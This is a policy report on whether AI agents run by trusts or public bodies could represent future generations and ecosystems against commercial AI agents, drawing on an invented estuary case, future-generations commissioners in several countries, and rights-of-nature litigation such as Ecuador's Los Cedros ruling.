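# Whether AI systems acting for a collective can protect future generations and nature against faster commercial agents

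## What is being asked, and who are the absent parties?

Companies have begun to use AI systems to negotiate contracts, prepare planning applications and answer officials. People not yet born, species and wetlands cannot send anyone to represent them in these exchanges, although the outcome may determine what they have to live on. An AI system can act for them only if an existing body runs it, such as a public agency, a trust or a community. This report asks whether such a system could keep to a long-term purpose against faster and more capable opponents. The answer depends partly on the technology, but much of it depends on the older problem of how anyone can act faithfully for those who cannot complain.

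### An estuary and a port

In an invented case, a public trust protects an estuary with mudflats, a saltmarsh and a small snail that lives nowhere else. A port company wants to deepen the channel and build a quay over part of the mud. The company's AI system drafts the planning applications and environmental statements, bargains with neighbouring landowners over access and compensation, and replies to each round of consultation within the hour. The trust has two part-time officers and forty years of survey records, and its trustees are wondering whether to run their own AI system.

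Most parts of this scenario already exist. *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (Duck, 2026) describes developers in England using AI to draft planning statements and collate environmental assessments, and residents using it to write objections. One service produces an objection letter for £45. AI agents also already negotiate terms with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). The invented parts are that a single system does all of the port company's work and that the trust might use one too.

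*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can make plans to reach goals, carry out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, requires only "a degree of autonomy". The looser definition fits the estuary case better, because a cautious trust would probably have an officer read each letter before it went out.

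The principal is the person or body an agent acts for, who can normally instruct, correct or dismiss it. The mandate is the written purpose, powers and limits that the agent works under. It is easy to leave gaps in a mandate. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it should come back for consent or whether it may pass work to other agents. Developers are looking for ways to close such gaps. *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, The Insider's Russian-language account of Financial Times reporting, describes talks between the AI developer Anthropic and law firms about agents that negotiate. One option under discussion is a document, signed by the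 user, that sets out what the agent may and may not do.

The port company's system is a commercial agent, meaning that it acts for a company or investor that judges it by returns. A public agent is an AI system that acts for a shared or absent interest on the instructions of a public body, trust or community. Legally, both are still tools. Kolt cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American common law on agency, for the position that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. At least one English planning authority takes a similar approach. Mid Devon District Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* requires applicants to declare any material use of generative AI and leaves responsibility for the contents with the applicant, agent or competent professional. The trust would have to answer for whatever its system sends out.

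Public bodies use AI in planning, but mostly for tasks other than representing absent parties. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a pilot, supported by the British government's housing ministry, in which AI helps planners group and summarise consultation responses. Such software organises other people's arguments, whereas a public agent would be assigned to argue for the mudflats.

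### Existence, language, organisation

An absent party is a person not yet born, or a species or ecosystem, that cannot speak, vote, pay or sue for itself.

The people who will live behind the saltmarsh in 2100 do not exist yet, so nobody can ask them what they want. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, points out that future people also cannot authorise a representative or hold one to account, which is a standing difficulty for theories of representation. Setälä adds that an energy policy and a social security reform may affect quite different groups of future people. In this case, people born in the next twenty years or so would earn wages from the quay, while the loss of the marsh as a flood barrier might fall mainly on people born after that. A representative of "future generations" would have to say which group it meant.

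The snails exist and a surveyor can count them, but they have no language. A falling count is evidence of harm, but it doesn't settle how much risk to the snails is acceptable in return for a hundred jobs. Somebody has to make that claim in words, and others have to accept that person's standing to make it. *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning* (2026), a study of AI systems as mediators for species and ecosystems, found that its participants were concerned with this second step. They looked beyond how well a tool could portray a non-human interest to how such a portrayal gains legitimacy and how people interpret it in a planning decision.

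The marsh also weakens the storm surges that reach several thousand households today. These people can speak, vote and sue, so they are not absent parties in the strict sense. But they are not organised, because each household gains only a little from the marsh and few would give up an evening to read an environmental statement.

A June 2025 vote in Los Angeles went against such an interest. The board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the regional air pollution authority, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas appliances, starting at $100 for furnaces and $50 for water heaters. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced more than 20,000 opposing comments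 to CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign but did not say who had paid for it.

The evidence doesn't fully support the headline, because it is unclear how the campaign used AI. The district wrote to a small sample of the senders (roughly 175, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*). Five replied, and three of them said they had sent nothing. A federal prosecutor had also threatened a legal challenge, and many people at the meeting had real worries about cost. The Coalition for Clean Air and other groups did back the rules. But a gas utility can work out what a rule will cost it and hire help accordingly, while the people whose lives the rules would have saved had no way of knowing it.

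### Why ordinary delegation fails

Delegation normally requires consent and control. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) sets out the legal definition, in which a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent must then act only for the principal's benefit.

The port company is in a familiar position, except that its agent is software and cannot consent to anything. The company writes the mandate, checks the results and changes supplier if the permits come late. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work well even here. Financial rewards may not change how an AI agent pursues a goal, a human supervisor may be unable to follow a very fast system, and nobody knows how to fine a program. Still, if the agent concedes too much to the landowners, the loss will eventually show up in the company's accounts.

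The trustees can instruct their AI system, correct it or switch it off, as in ordinary delegation, but the snails and the people of 2100 have no such control over the trust. A system that followed the trustees' instructions perfectly would therefore solve only half of the problem. If the trustees grew tired or came to rely on the port company's donations, the system would still carry out their weaker instructions, and the injured parties could not complain.

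Removing the trustees would not help. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) mentions possible agents that represent no particular client and operate independently, in line with consensus opinion and society's objectives. A weak board could not influence such an agent, but nobody would have a clear right to correct it. Kolt instead suggests making agents loyal to a wider set of social interests as well as to their users. The port company's own system would then have to give some weight to the marsh. That would help the estuary even without a public agent, provided that someone could check the system, but the company would have little reason to adopt it voluntarily.

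### Voice, veto and irreversible loss

Voice is the power to be heard in a decision without the power to stop it. Public bodies use it often. In 2024–25, England's Environment Agency made 12,324 consultation responses on 9,635 proposed developments, where the decisions rested with planning authorities. Voice is worth less when it comes late, as it often does. In a letter to planning authorities on 23 February, Northern Ireland's environment agency, NIEA (2026), acknowledged "continued delays" in its advice. A public agent could help by reading an application on the day it arrives and drafting a reply by that evening.

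It is less certain that public bodies would have to consider what an AI system submits. According to Planning Magazine, SB 1159, a California bill introduced in February 2026, would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback and clarify that "member of the public" excludes AI systems. In England, the Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* responds to councils' reports of overlong submissions, some with invented policy or case law, and tells AI platforms not to encourage automated mass submissions. A trust whose system answered every filing overnight might have its letters treated as mass submissions too. It would do better to send fewer letters, each with a named officer responsible for it.

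A veto is the power to block or suspend a decision, directly or through a court. Setälä gives the example of Israel's commissioner for future generations, who between 2001 and 2006 could delay policy, which amounts to a temporary veto. The office lasted one parliamentary term. A veto protects whatever is already in place. On the estuary that is the marsh, but in Los Angeles a veto over new rules would have protected the gas furnaces, when the people with most to lose needed the rules to pass.

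How much a veto matters depends on whether a mistake can be put right. If the trust loses an argument about the dredging season, it can argue again next year, but if the quay buries the last mud in which the snails live, the loss is irreversible. The trust must therefore defeat every application, because a single approval is enough to destroy the mud. Suppose that each application has a 95 percent chance of refusal, regardless of what happened to earlier ones. The mud then has about a 36 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of surviving twenty applications. Real refusals are not independent, since a council may harden its view or wear down, but the calculation shows why it matters if an AI agent makes applications cheaper to draft. The company can then afford a twentieth attempt, and a trust that has a voice but no veto cannot end the series.

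### The case for the port

The port company may still be in the right. Setälä counts traffic infrastructure and education among the investments that people make now mostly to benefit later generations. A quay may be used for a century, and the taxes on its trade may pay for schools and sea walls. If the trust blocked the quay, people born in 2060 might be poorer as a result, and they might reasonably ask who had authorised the trust to make that decision.

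Future generations' approval is an awkward guide, however. Baumann (2020), in *Representing future generations in the political process*, warns that later generations will not necessarily be wiser or more compassionate than the present one, and that their values depend partly on what people choose now. A town's residents will probably endorse the decision that shaped them, whether they grew up on port wages or beside the marsh. Baumann adds that greater wealth can enable greater harm, as it did with factory farming, and that future people may neglect animals much as living people do. These points count against simply deferring to future generations, but they also weaken the argument from growth, which depends on later generations using their wealth well. They also mean that the absent parties can have opposed interests, so a trust for the estuary may one day have to protect its snails against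 the wishes of the residents' grandchildren. Baumann still concludes that the benefits of representing future generations probably outweigh the risks.

The argument from growth is strongest where money can replace what the port destroys. A richer town can build a flood wall in place of the marsh, but it cannot bring back the snail. A sensible mandate would therefore let the trust bargain over most of the estuary, rather than oppose any port, and resist most strongly where the losses would be permanent. Delay can also cause permanent losses, as the estimate of deaths in Los Angeles shows, and the mandate would have to allow for those too.

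### Four questions that evidence can answer

Whether an AI system could protect the estuary is too broad a question to test as it stands. It divides into four.

1. Can anyone specify the interest? "Protect the estuary" has to become instructions that choose between real options, down to how much less a flood in 2100 should count than one next winter. One test is to give the same mandate to several people and AI systems and see whether they agree on cases that its drafters never considered.
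2. Can anyone hold the representative to it? This applies to the trustees as much as to their software. An outsider with access to the records should be able to notice a departure from the mandate and have the power to stop it.
3. Can it withstand a stronger and faster opponent? *Virtual Agent Economies* raises the concern that an unfair division of resources among AI agents may lead to an unfair division of value among people. Experimenters can look for this effect directly: they keep the dispute the same, change the AI model or the response time on one side, and compare the terms that result.
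4. Can it last? The snails need protection for as long as there are snails. Over that time the trust will change its AI model, its supplier and all of its trustees, and its decisions should not shift with them when the facts have stayed the same.

Success on one question can make failure on another more harmful. A highly capable agent with a badly drafted mandate could bargain away the wrong mudflat faster than two part-time officers would. Only the third question is mainly about the power of AI systems. Human advocates, guardians and trustees have faced the other three for decades, and their record is the longest available evidence.

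## Who may speak for people not yet born, and what have their official advocates achieved?

Several countries have appointed an official or committee to do for future people what the trust hopes to do for its estuary. Their record shows what such a mandate can achieve with ordinary human staff. The first question, though, is whether anyone can speak for people not yet born.

### Authorisation, ignorance and identity

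Future people cannot authorise or dismiss a representative, so Setälä expects two kinds of failure. Misrepresentation occurs when an advocate gets future people's interests wrong because of bad forecasts, bias or convenience. Negligence occurs when decision-makers could know what future people will need but give it little or no weight.

Anyone can claim to speak for people not yet born, who, unlike living people, cannot protest when they are misrepresented. Setälä's examples of such claims range from keeping the environment liveable to re-establishing an empire. On the estuary, the port company could say that its quay would benefit the townspeople's great-grandchildren, whether or not that was true.

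Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, replies that representation doesn't always require control. A delegate follows instructions, whereas a trustee judges what is best for the people concerned, and future people can have only trustees. Zwarthoed borrows a distinction from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge. Under a "sanction model", constituents watch their representative and punish failure. Under a "selection model", they concentrate on choosing someone whose aims already match theirs, as people do with judges and nannies. But judges and nannies are also supervised, since appeal courts can overturn rulings and parents can check on their children. The estuary trust could select an AI system carefully by testing it on hundreds of old planning cases, but it would still need someone to notice if the system behaved differently on a new one.

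A separate objection is that nobody knows what people will value in a century. Zwarthoed answers that they will still need clean water, fresh air and adequate food, and that the present generation partly shapes the next one's values through education and institutions. This reply is stronger for flood protection than for the snail, because the people living behind the marsh in 2100 will not want their homes flooded, but nobody can say how much of their income they would give up to protect the snail.

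In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit raised a further difficulty, the non-identity problem. Suppose that the council approves the quay. Workers move in, couples meet who would otherwise never have met, and different children are born. After a few generations, the town's residents are people who would not have existed without the quay. If a flood ruins their homes, they can hardly complain that the decision left them worse off. Zwarthoed points out that a representative would therefore, oddly, be speaking for the interests of the people represented whichever way the vote went.

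Zwarthoed leaves the problem open. *Climate crisis, intergenerational domination and representation of future generations* (Ojanen, 2019) lists several replies. One is to judge outcomes impersonally, so that a flooded town is worse than a dry one whoever lives there. Another is to set a threshold and count people as harmed if they fall below it, even if the alternative was never to exist. Ojanen adds that people need not approve of whatever led to their birth, and gives the Second World War as an example. The threshold is the easiest to put into a mandate, because a trust can set a maximum flood risk for the houses behind the marsh without knowing who will live in them.

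### Reserved seats and a fourth branch

Even if future people can have trustees, only people alive now can choose them. In *Representing future generations*, Thompson says democracy is prone to presentism, a "bias in the laws in favour of present over future generations". A reform that relies on present voters may reproduce that bias.

Zwarthoed surveys several proposals for representing people not yet born. Andrew Dobson would reserve seats in parliament and let only citizens with a strong concern for sustainability elect the members. Kristian Skagen Ekeli objects that environmentalists hold too narrow a range of views about what future generations need, and would instead give every citizen a second vote to fill perhaps 5 percent of the seats. A qualified majority of those members could delay a harmful law for two years or until the next election. But citizens might give their second vote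 to whichever party asked the least of them. Thompson prefers an assembly of randomly chosen citizens, whose careers don't depend on pleasing voters. These citizens may lack expertise, and it is unclear why they would care about the future more than anyone else does.

The political theorist Jörg Tremmel proposes a fourth branch of government in *Updating Democracy for Future Generations*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council. Elected politicians would appoint its members but could not dismiss them at will. The branch could introduce bills in parliament but could not suspend or block anyone else's. Tremmel compares it with the courts, which are also unelected but which most scholars think serve democracy well. He expects most of its bills to fail unnoticed in committee, but hopes a few would win over legislators, the press and the public.

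A right to propose laws suits people who need a new rule, as in Los Angeles, but it would do little for the mudflats.

Tremmel also imagines an election in which everyone born in the next 200 years could vote on energy policy alongside today's citizens. He thinks every party would rush to rewrite its platform. Living people would be a permanent minority in such an election, and Zwarthoed accepts that equal votes might give the future too much priority. None of these proposals includes a formula for how much influence future people should have.

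### A representative in the room

Zwarthoed discusses a more awkward objection, which Karsten Klint Jensen named after Baron Münchhausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The objection is that if living people don't care enough about the future, nobody can trust the representatives they appoint, and if they do care enough, they don't need representatives. Zwarthoed answers that having a representative may change what people care about, and this can be tested.

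*Negotiating with the Future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) tested this with students at Kochi University of Technology in Japan. Groups of three played one after another, each group representing a generation. The first group chose between option A, worth 3,600 yen, and option B, worth 2,700 yen. Each time a group chose A, both options shrank by 900 yen for the groups after it, but if it chose B, the next group faced the same amounts.

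If five groups in a row take A, they receive 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen, for a total of 9,000. If all five take B, they receive 2,700 yen each, for a total of 13,500. But each group earns 900 yen more by taking A, and later groups cannot reward or punish it.

In 35 of the groups, one student drew a card with instructions to negotiate for the benefit of the groups that came later. This representative had to announce the role to the other two students, and all three still shared whatever money the group won. Of these 35 groups, 21 (60 percent) chose the sustainable option B, compared with 7 of the 25 groups without a representative (28 percent). Discussions lasted nearly six minutes on average in groups with a representative and three and a half minutes in groups without one.

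The experimenters also measured how much each student generally cared about other people's gains. Without a representative, a group chose B only if all three members were "pro-social" in this sense, and even then less than half the time. With a representative, groups with only one or two pro-social members often chose B. This partly answers Jensen, because the representative seems to have changed the choices of groups that did not already care enough.

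The representatives were less reliable than the headline result suggests. By the end of the discussion, only about 70 percent of them favoured B. Within a few minutes, the rest had come to favour A, which gave them a few hundred yen at the expense of the people they represented. Nobody could sanction them for it. An AI system in their role would have no share in the money, but the body that instructs it might, as a trust would if it relied on the port company's donations.

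The experiment was small, and Kamijo and colleagues published it as a preliminary working paper. Later groups could see earlier choices on a whiteboard, so the 60 decisions were not independent. The representatives also knew exactly what later groups wanted: more yen. The experiment therefore offers evidence on whether representatives neglect later groups' interests, but not on whether they misrepresent them.

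Negotiators often appear to neglect future generations when no one represents them. *Study suggests present generation's negotiators ignore consequences for future generations* (Reinke, 2023), a University of Hildesheim press release, summarises five experiments with 524 participants by researchers there and at Leuphana University Lüneburg. Negotiators favoured their own generation when helping the next would have required a sacrifice. They still did so when helping required none, and when the consequences for later people became more severe. The result where helping required no sacrifice is the most encouraging for an advocate who can speak but has no veto, since just raising the matter may help in such cases. A reminder is less likely to be enough where the port would lose money.

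Kamijo and colleagues report that some Japanese districts already use the method in local policy discussions, asking certain participants to speak as if they came from the distant future. Setälä describes an exercise by Hara and colleagues (2019) in which half of the participants played future people and dressed for the part. Hara and colleagues found that such exercises can change which policies people prioritize. That still falls short of changing a budget, which would require the people making the sacrifice to keep making it after the exercise ended.

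### Israel and Hungary

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 under Judge Shlomo Shoham. A committee of three Knesset members and three academics and experts selected candidates for commissioner, and the Speaker appointed one. The mandate covered almost everything, from natural resources and education to the economy and technology. The commissioner could demand documents from ministries, local authorities and state companies, including documents they preferred to keep private. Zwarthoed reports that Shoham asked for data on water pollution and for the medical files of workers who had fallen ill at a government chemical plant.

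He could delay any bill that mattered to future generations because the law entitled him to enough time to prepare an opinion on it. Delaying the state budget could have forced an election, and he used this leverage to make the government enact a law on integrating children with special needs into the education system.

This is the clearest example of one of these offices changing a law, though many of the people who benefited were already alive. A broad mandate permits that, and education does matter to future people. But an official with limited time may find it easier to win cases for living children, whose parents can vote, than for people not yet born.

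Nobody replaced the commissioner in 2006, and in 2010 the Knesset voted to dissolve the commission on the grounds that it cost too much and had too much power to interfere. Setälä suggests that official doubts about the commission's legitimacy may have mattered less than the powerful present-day interests it had offended.

Hungary created a separate ombudsman for future generations in late 2007, after a campaign by the non-governmental organisation Védegylet (Protect the Future). Sándor Fülöp took office in May 2008. A new constitution, in force from January 2012, merged the country's four ombudsman offices into one. The advocate for future generations became a deputy, who can propose a court case but needs the chief ombudsman to bring it. Zwarthoed considers the deputy's mandate too narrow as well, because it covers the environment and cultural heritage but not pensions or the wider economy.

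The work continued, and in 2013 the deputy helped investigate more than 400 complaints, commented on more than 50 legislative proposals and was involved in two court cases. Zwarthoed names no law or permit that turned out differently as a result, so these figures measure the deputy's activity rather than his achievements. Hungary's advocate clearly failed to prevent the loss of his own independence.

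### Finland and the United Nations

Finland's Committee for the Future began in 1993, after a severe economic crisis, and became permanent in 2000. It consists of 17 members of parliament from different parties. It cannot draft laws or review the budget. The government sends it reports on long-term subjects such as employment, population and scenarios for Russia, and the committee hears experts and drafts a response. Parliament then debates the committee's proposals. According to research that Zwarthoed cites, it has rarely rejected them completely.

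That sounds like influence, although Zwarthoed gives no example of a decision that the committee reversed or failed to reverse. A committee of politicians may also avoid proposals that their colleagues would reject. Its members have to win elections, so they are hardly independent of present voters.

At the United Nations, even an advisory role has met resistance. In 1992 Malta proposed a guardian who would argue for future generations in international institutions but make no decisions. The proposal was not adopted. A draft text for the Rio+20 summit in 2012 included a high-level representative for future generations. The European Union supported the idea, but many other countries opposed it, and the final text left it out. Opponents said the representative would threaten national sovereignty, add to the bureaucracy and favour the future too much.

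### Wales after ten years

Wales gave its commissioner fewer powers than Israel did, but responsibility for a much broader law. In *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing for the Welsh parliament (the Senedd), Minnis (2026) explains that the 2015 Act sets national well-being goals and places duties on public bodies. The Future Generations Commissioner and the Auditor General oversee how those bodies carry out their duties.

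The commissioner's strongest power is a formal review under section 20 of the Act. Public bodies must supply evidence and respond to the recommendations, but they don't have to follow them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, carried out the only two such reviews in ten years. Her successor, Derek Walker, told an inquiry by the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that his was "the weakest type of Commissioner role" (*Fit for the Future?*, 2026).

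Lack of money further limits the power. An academic witness told the inquiry that the office receives £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion, or roughly £1 for every £19,000. Reviews are expensive, and Howe said that commissioners depended on ministers to pay for them. An accounting rule also stops the office from carrying over reserves for this purpose. The government can therefore influence whether the commissioner can afford to review it, which the committee called unacceptable.

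Cheap AI systems might help with some of the routine work. Walker wants public bodies to be required to send him their objectives, plans and annual reports, because they are hard to keep track of at present. Software could read all these documents within a day of their arrival, but only if somebody first obliges the bodies to send them.

In 2025 the Auditor General concluded that the Act was influencing long-term planning and some daily decisions in some public bodies, but that others had given it little or no explicit thought. He said it "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended". The Senedd committee reached a similar view. Neither could say whether the Act was good value for money, and the Auditor General thought this might be impossible to establish.

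It is just as hard to establish what the commissioner changed. In a 2026 parliamentary answer (Senedd, *WQ98173*), the Welsh Government called the commissioner "a leading contributory factor" in the socially responsible procurement duty of 2023, which concerns how public bodies buy goods and services. *Future generations don't have a vote*, by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, says that Walker forced the government to address all types of pollution in all Welsh rivers, not only the protected ones. Both accounts come from interested parties. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the Senedd inquiry that it was unclear whether the section 20 reviews had led to any change. Howe said that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough, and such successes leave little evidence.

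The failures are easier to find. Campaigners challenged planning decisions on fast-food outlets under the Act and lost, and several organisations told the inquiry that nobody had yet used it successfully to challenge a public body's decision. The Welsh Government says it deliberately chose not to give people legally enforceable rights under the Act. Caer Smyth, another academic witness, believes a court could review some of the duties. But these duties concern procedure, so a judge would mostly ask whether a council had taken the long term into account, not whether it had decided well. On the estuary, a council could carefully consider the year 2100 and still approve the quay.

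Elections have added further uncertainty. In March 2026 the Welsh Government (2026) was asked to keep responsibility for the Act with the First Minister, and answered that this would be "a political decision" for whoever held the post after the May election. It also told the Senedd inquiry that it could not assume a future minister would want to complete the evaluation of the Act that officials had begun to plan.

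After the election, Rhun ap Iorwerth of Plaid Cymru was named First Minister. In *A Warning from the Future*, Walker (2026) urged the new government to think in terms of 100 years instead of 100 days. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, in *Wales must think 100 years ahead not 100 days*, also asked the new Senedd to set up its own Committee for the Future. By July the new government's well-being objectives were still to come, according to the Commissioner's *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026). It is too early to tell whether the change of government has strengthened or weakened the Commissioner's office.

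### Power and survival

The four national bodies are few enough to compare directly.

| Body | Main source of influence | Who could weaken or end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission | Could delay bills, including the budget | The Knesset, which also paid for it | Operated 2001–2006, then had no successor |
| Hungary's separate ombudsman | Could choose cases and speak independently | The makers of a new constitution | Served 2008–2012, then became a deputy |
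| Finland's committee | Comments on long-term policy from inside parliament | Parliament, whose members sit on it | Began in 1993, permanent since 2000 |
| Wales's commissioner | Can review public bodies, which must reply | Ministers, through funding, and the Senedd, through legislation | In its eleventh year |

At first sight, greater power seems to have made these offices close sooner. Israel's commissioner, who had the most power to delay decisions, lasted one term, and the Knesset gave his power to interfere as a reason for closing the commission. Researchers Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor McKillop used the case to warn the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee against creating an overly powerful commissioner.

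However, Hungary's separate ombudsman was the shortest-lived of the four and had no comparable power to hold up a budget. The new constitution also removed three other ombudsmen's offices unrelated to future generations, so a general reorganisation explains the abolition at least as well as a reaction against this office does. The United Nations proposals also failed, although they offered no power of delay. With so few cases, one can conclude only that a power to delay gives present politicians a motive to abolish an office. Whether they act on it depends on how easily they can do so and on who would object.

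Finland's committee has members from several parties, so a new majority that abolished it would lose something that partly belonged to its own side. This advantage has little to do with the committee's powers. Zwarthoed draws a related lesson from Israel and Hungary, that these institutions are hard to maintain if citizens and officials are not convinced they are needed.

An office can survive for a long time without succeeding, because nobody has much reason to close one that never stops anything. Zwarthoed cites more optimistic research by Ludvig Beckman and Fredrik Uggla, who found that ombudsmen can be effective without powers to compel or punish. The Welsh record offers some support for this, mostly where public bodies were willing to cooperate.

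The trust on the estuary would face the same problem with a capable AI system. If the system raised well-founded objections to every application, the port's supporters might find it easier to cut the trust's funding or rewrite its mandate than to answer the objections. Better arguments would not prevent this, and repeated victories might bring it on sooner. The trust could not simply demand to be made permanent either. Tremmel regards an unelected office for future generations as legitimate only while the law can revoke its status, which is how Israel's office ended.

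The Senedd committee has proposed changes that would test these explanations. It wants the next government to consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges and having the Senedd, instead of ministers, appoint and fund the office. With the second change, the commissioner would no longer depend on the government for the money to review the government's work. The change would not protect the office from parliament, though, and Israel's parliament closed the commission it funded.

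## What have legal rights and guardians done for rivers and forests?

The commissioners for future generations depended for their funding and survival on the politicians they were supposed to question. Governments can't close courts as easily, so some campaigners have instead sought rights for rivers and forests that a judge can enforce. In Qubit's Hungarian interview *A halak nem mehetnek bíróságra* ("Fish can't go to court"), Barbara Jakkel, a legal scholar at the University of Debrecen, counts 703 such initiatives in 67 countries. That figure measures interest better than success. *The Impact of the Rights of Nature* (2024), a study by the MOTH Project at New York University's law school, reports that an earlier count of 493 from the same database included non-binding declarations, and that only about two-thirds of the initiatives had been approved.

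### Stone's polluted stream

In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the law professor Christopher Stone proposed legal rights for natural objects. He wanted the law to treat them as it already treated people and companies in three ways: a natural object should be able to start a legal action, a court should count harm to it when deciding the case, and any remedy should benefit it. These rights would not forbid cutting down every tree. Stone pointed out that people have rights too, and the state could still execute them.

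His main example is a polluted stream, which met none of them. Under the common law, generally only a landowner downstream could sue the polluter. The landowners might be polluters themselves or depend on the polluter for their living. Each might also lose too little to justify suing. If a factory costs a hundred owners $10,000 a year in total, each loses only about $100, which won't pay for a lawyer. The households behind the saltmarsh have the same problem.

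If an owner did sue, the court weighed the factory's costs against the owners' economic losses and ignored the fish and turtles. If the owner won damages, none of the money went towards repairing the stream. Stone imagines pollution that does $10,000 of damage a year to the stream but only $3,000 to the owners who sue. If cleaning up cost the factory $6,000, it would pay the owners $3,000 and carry on polluting, but it would clean up if it had to pay the whole $10,000. A court order to stop might not help either, because the owners could agree to drop it for, say, $4,000, which would leave both them and the factory better off.

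Stone proposed a guardian, a person or body with legal authority to act for someone who cannot. Courts already appointed guardians for adults who could no longer manage their affairs. A conservation group could ask to become the stream's guardian. If appointed, it could inspect the water, speak at hearings and sue in the stream's name. Damages would go into a trust fund to pay for repairs and the guardian's fees. Stone said the guardian could also be seen as a guardian of unborn generations, since it would bring claims that nobody else was there to bring.

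Stone answered the objection that nobody knows what a river wants by saying that a lawn's need for water is fairly obvious when it turns yellow. This is a good answer about needs, but it doesn't settle how much people should give up to meet them. In another of his examples, a power station would save a million homes $1 a year each, but its warm water would kill a rare kind of sea urchin, and preventing this would use up the whole saving. The urchins' needs are clear. Stone suggested that the company might start a colony elsewhere, but that would not help the estuary's snail if it could live nowhere else. He proposed near-absolute constitutional protection for a few irreplaceable things, and accepted that choosing them would require open value judgments.

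The proposal could also harm the stream. If the guardian sued and lost, the judgment would bind the stream, so a careless guardian could be worse than none. Stone recognised that supervising the guardian would be especially difficult because no human beneficiary would be watching out of self-interest. He suggested borrowing from charity law, under which an attorney general commonly oversees charities.

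American courts did not take up the idea at first. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 that the Sierra Club, a conservation group, had no standing to sue over a resort planned by the Walt Disney Company. Justice William O. Douglas cited Stone in his dissent, according to the USC Gould School of Law.

### Los Cedros

In 2008 Ecuador became the first country to put the rights of nature in its constitution. Any citizen can ask the authorities to uphold these rights. The most important test so far concerns Los Cedros, a cloud forest with more than 200 species at high risk of extinction, including the spectacled bear.

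In March 2017 Ecuador's government granted the state mining company, ENAMI, two concessions to look for metals in Los Cedros. They covered 68 percent of the forest, according to Mongabay's *Mining company pressing to enter Ecuador's Los Cedros Protected Forest* (2020). In December the environment ministry registered the first phase of exploration under a procedure meant for projects with little impact.

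The municipality of Cotacachi sued the environment minister and ENAMI's general manager in November 2018. A local judge took eight days to reject the case as an administrative matter. In June 2019 a provincial court reversed that decision because the government had not consulted nearby communities, but did not rule on the rights of nature. ENAMI kept exploring in the forest anyway, according to a summary of the Mongabay article in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ecuador*.

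Ecuador's Constitutional Court then selected the case for review and heard from biologists, villagers, mining companies and ENAMI's Canadian partner, Cornerstone. It issued its decision, *Ruling No. 1149-19-JP/21* (2021), three years after the municipality had sued. The vote was seven to two, according to the campaign group CELDF's *Los Cedros Forest Ecuador Constitutional Court Decision Highlights and Excerpts*.

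Ecuador's Constitutional Court found that the environment ministry had violated the forest's rights and local people's rights to water and consultation. It confirmed that the permits were void and banned all mining and other extraction in the forest. The companies had to remove anything they had built and replant at their own expense. The court gave the ministry six months to begin a management plan with local residents and scientists, and told the Ombudsman's Office to visit the site regularly and report.

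At Los Cedros, the ban matters more than the voided permits. A company that loses because nobody consulted the neighbours can hold a consultation and apply again, as the port company could on the estuary. The finding on the rights of nature at Los Cedros supported an order that ruled out further attempts, at least inside the forest's boundary.

The judges disagreed about what to do when nobody knows how much damage a project will cause. Ecuador's constitution requires the state to take precautions against activities that may lead to extinctions or the destruction of ecosystems. The majority held that if there was a risk of serious and irreversible harm and the science was uncertain, the state had to act without waiting for proof. Judge Carmen Corral Ponce dissented, arguing that the effects of mining are well known, so the proper response was to manage them through impact studies, permits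 and inspections. She thought the ruling gave the impression that any risk was enough for a ban. She also pointed out that the constitution permits mining in exceptional cases even in national protected areas, if the state declares it to be in the national interest. She would have given the companies a reasonable time to produce serious studies.

Corral's approach is fairer to a company that has already invested relying on valid permits. It works well if further study can settle the matter, but the majority thought the forest was too complex for anyone to calculate the probabilities. On the estuary, ignorance about the snail would count against the quay under the majority's approach, but under Corral's it would be a reason to commission another study. A company whose AI system drafts such studies cheaply could keep supplying them.

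### What happened in the forest

The NYU MOTH Project visited Los Cedros in October 2022 and May 2024, interviewed people involved in the case and scored compliance with each order from 1 to 5. ENAMI and Cornerstone got a 5 for leaving. Mining had stopped and no mining infrastructure remained. But the companies had only been exploring. They had cut trails and taken samples without building much, so leaving was easier than closing a working mine would have been.

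The government did less well. The study found gaps in its compliance, threats from mining in the surrounding area and too little support for the scientists and residents who look after the forest. The founder of the reserve, who had led its defence for decades and played a key part in the lawsuit, had recently died. The project promotes the rights of nature and so may look for good news, but others can easily check its main finding. It is less clear how the forest's animals and plants are doing, because a species can keep declining for other reasons even if a company obeys every order.

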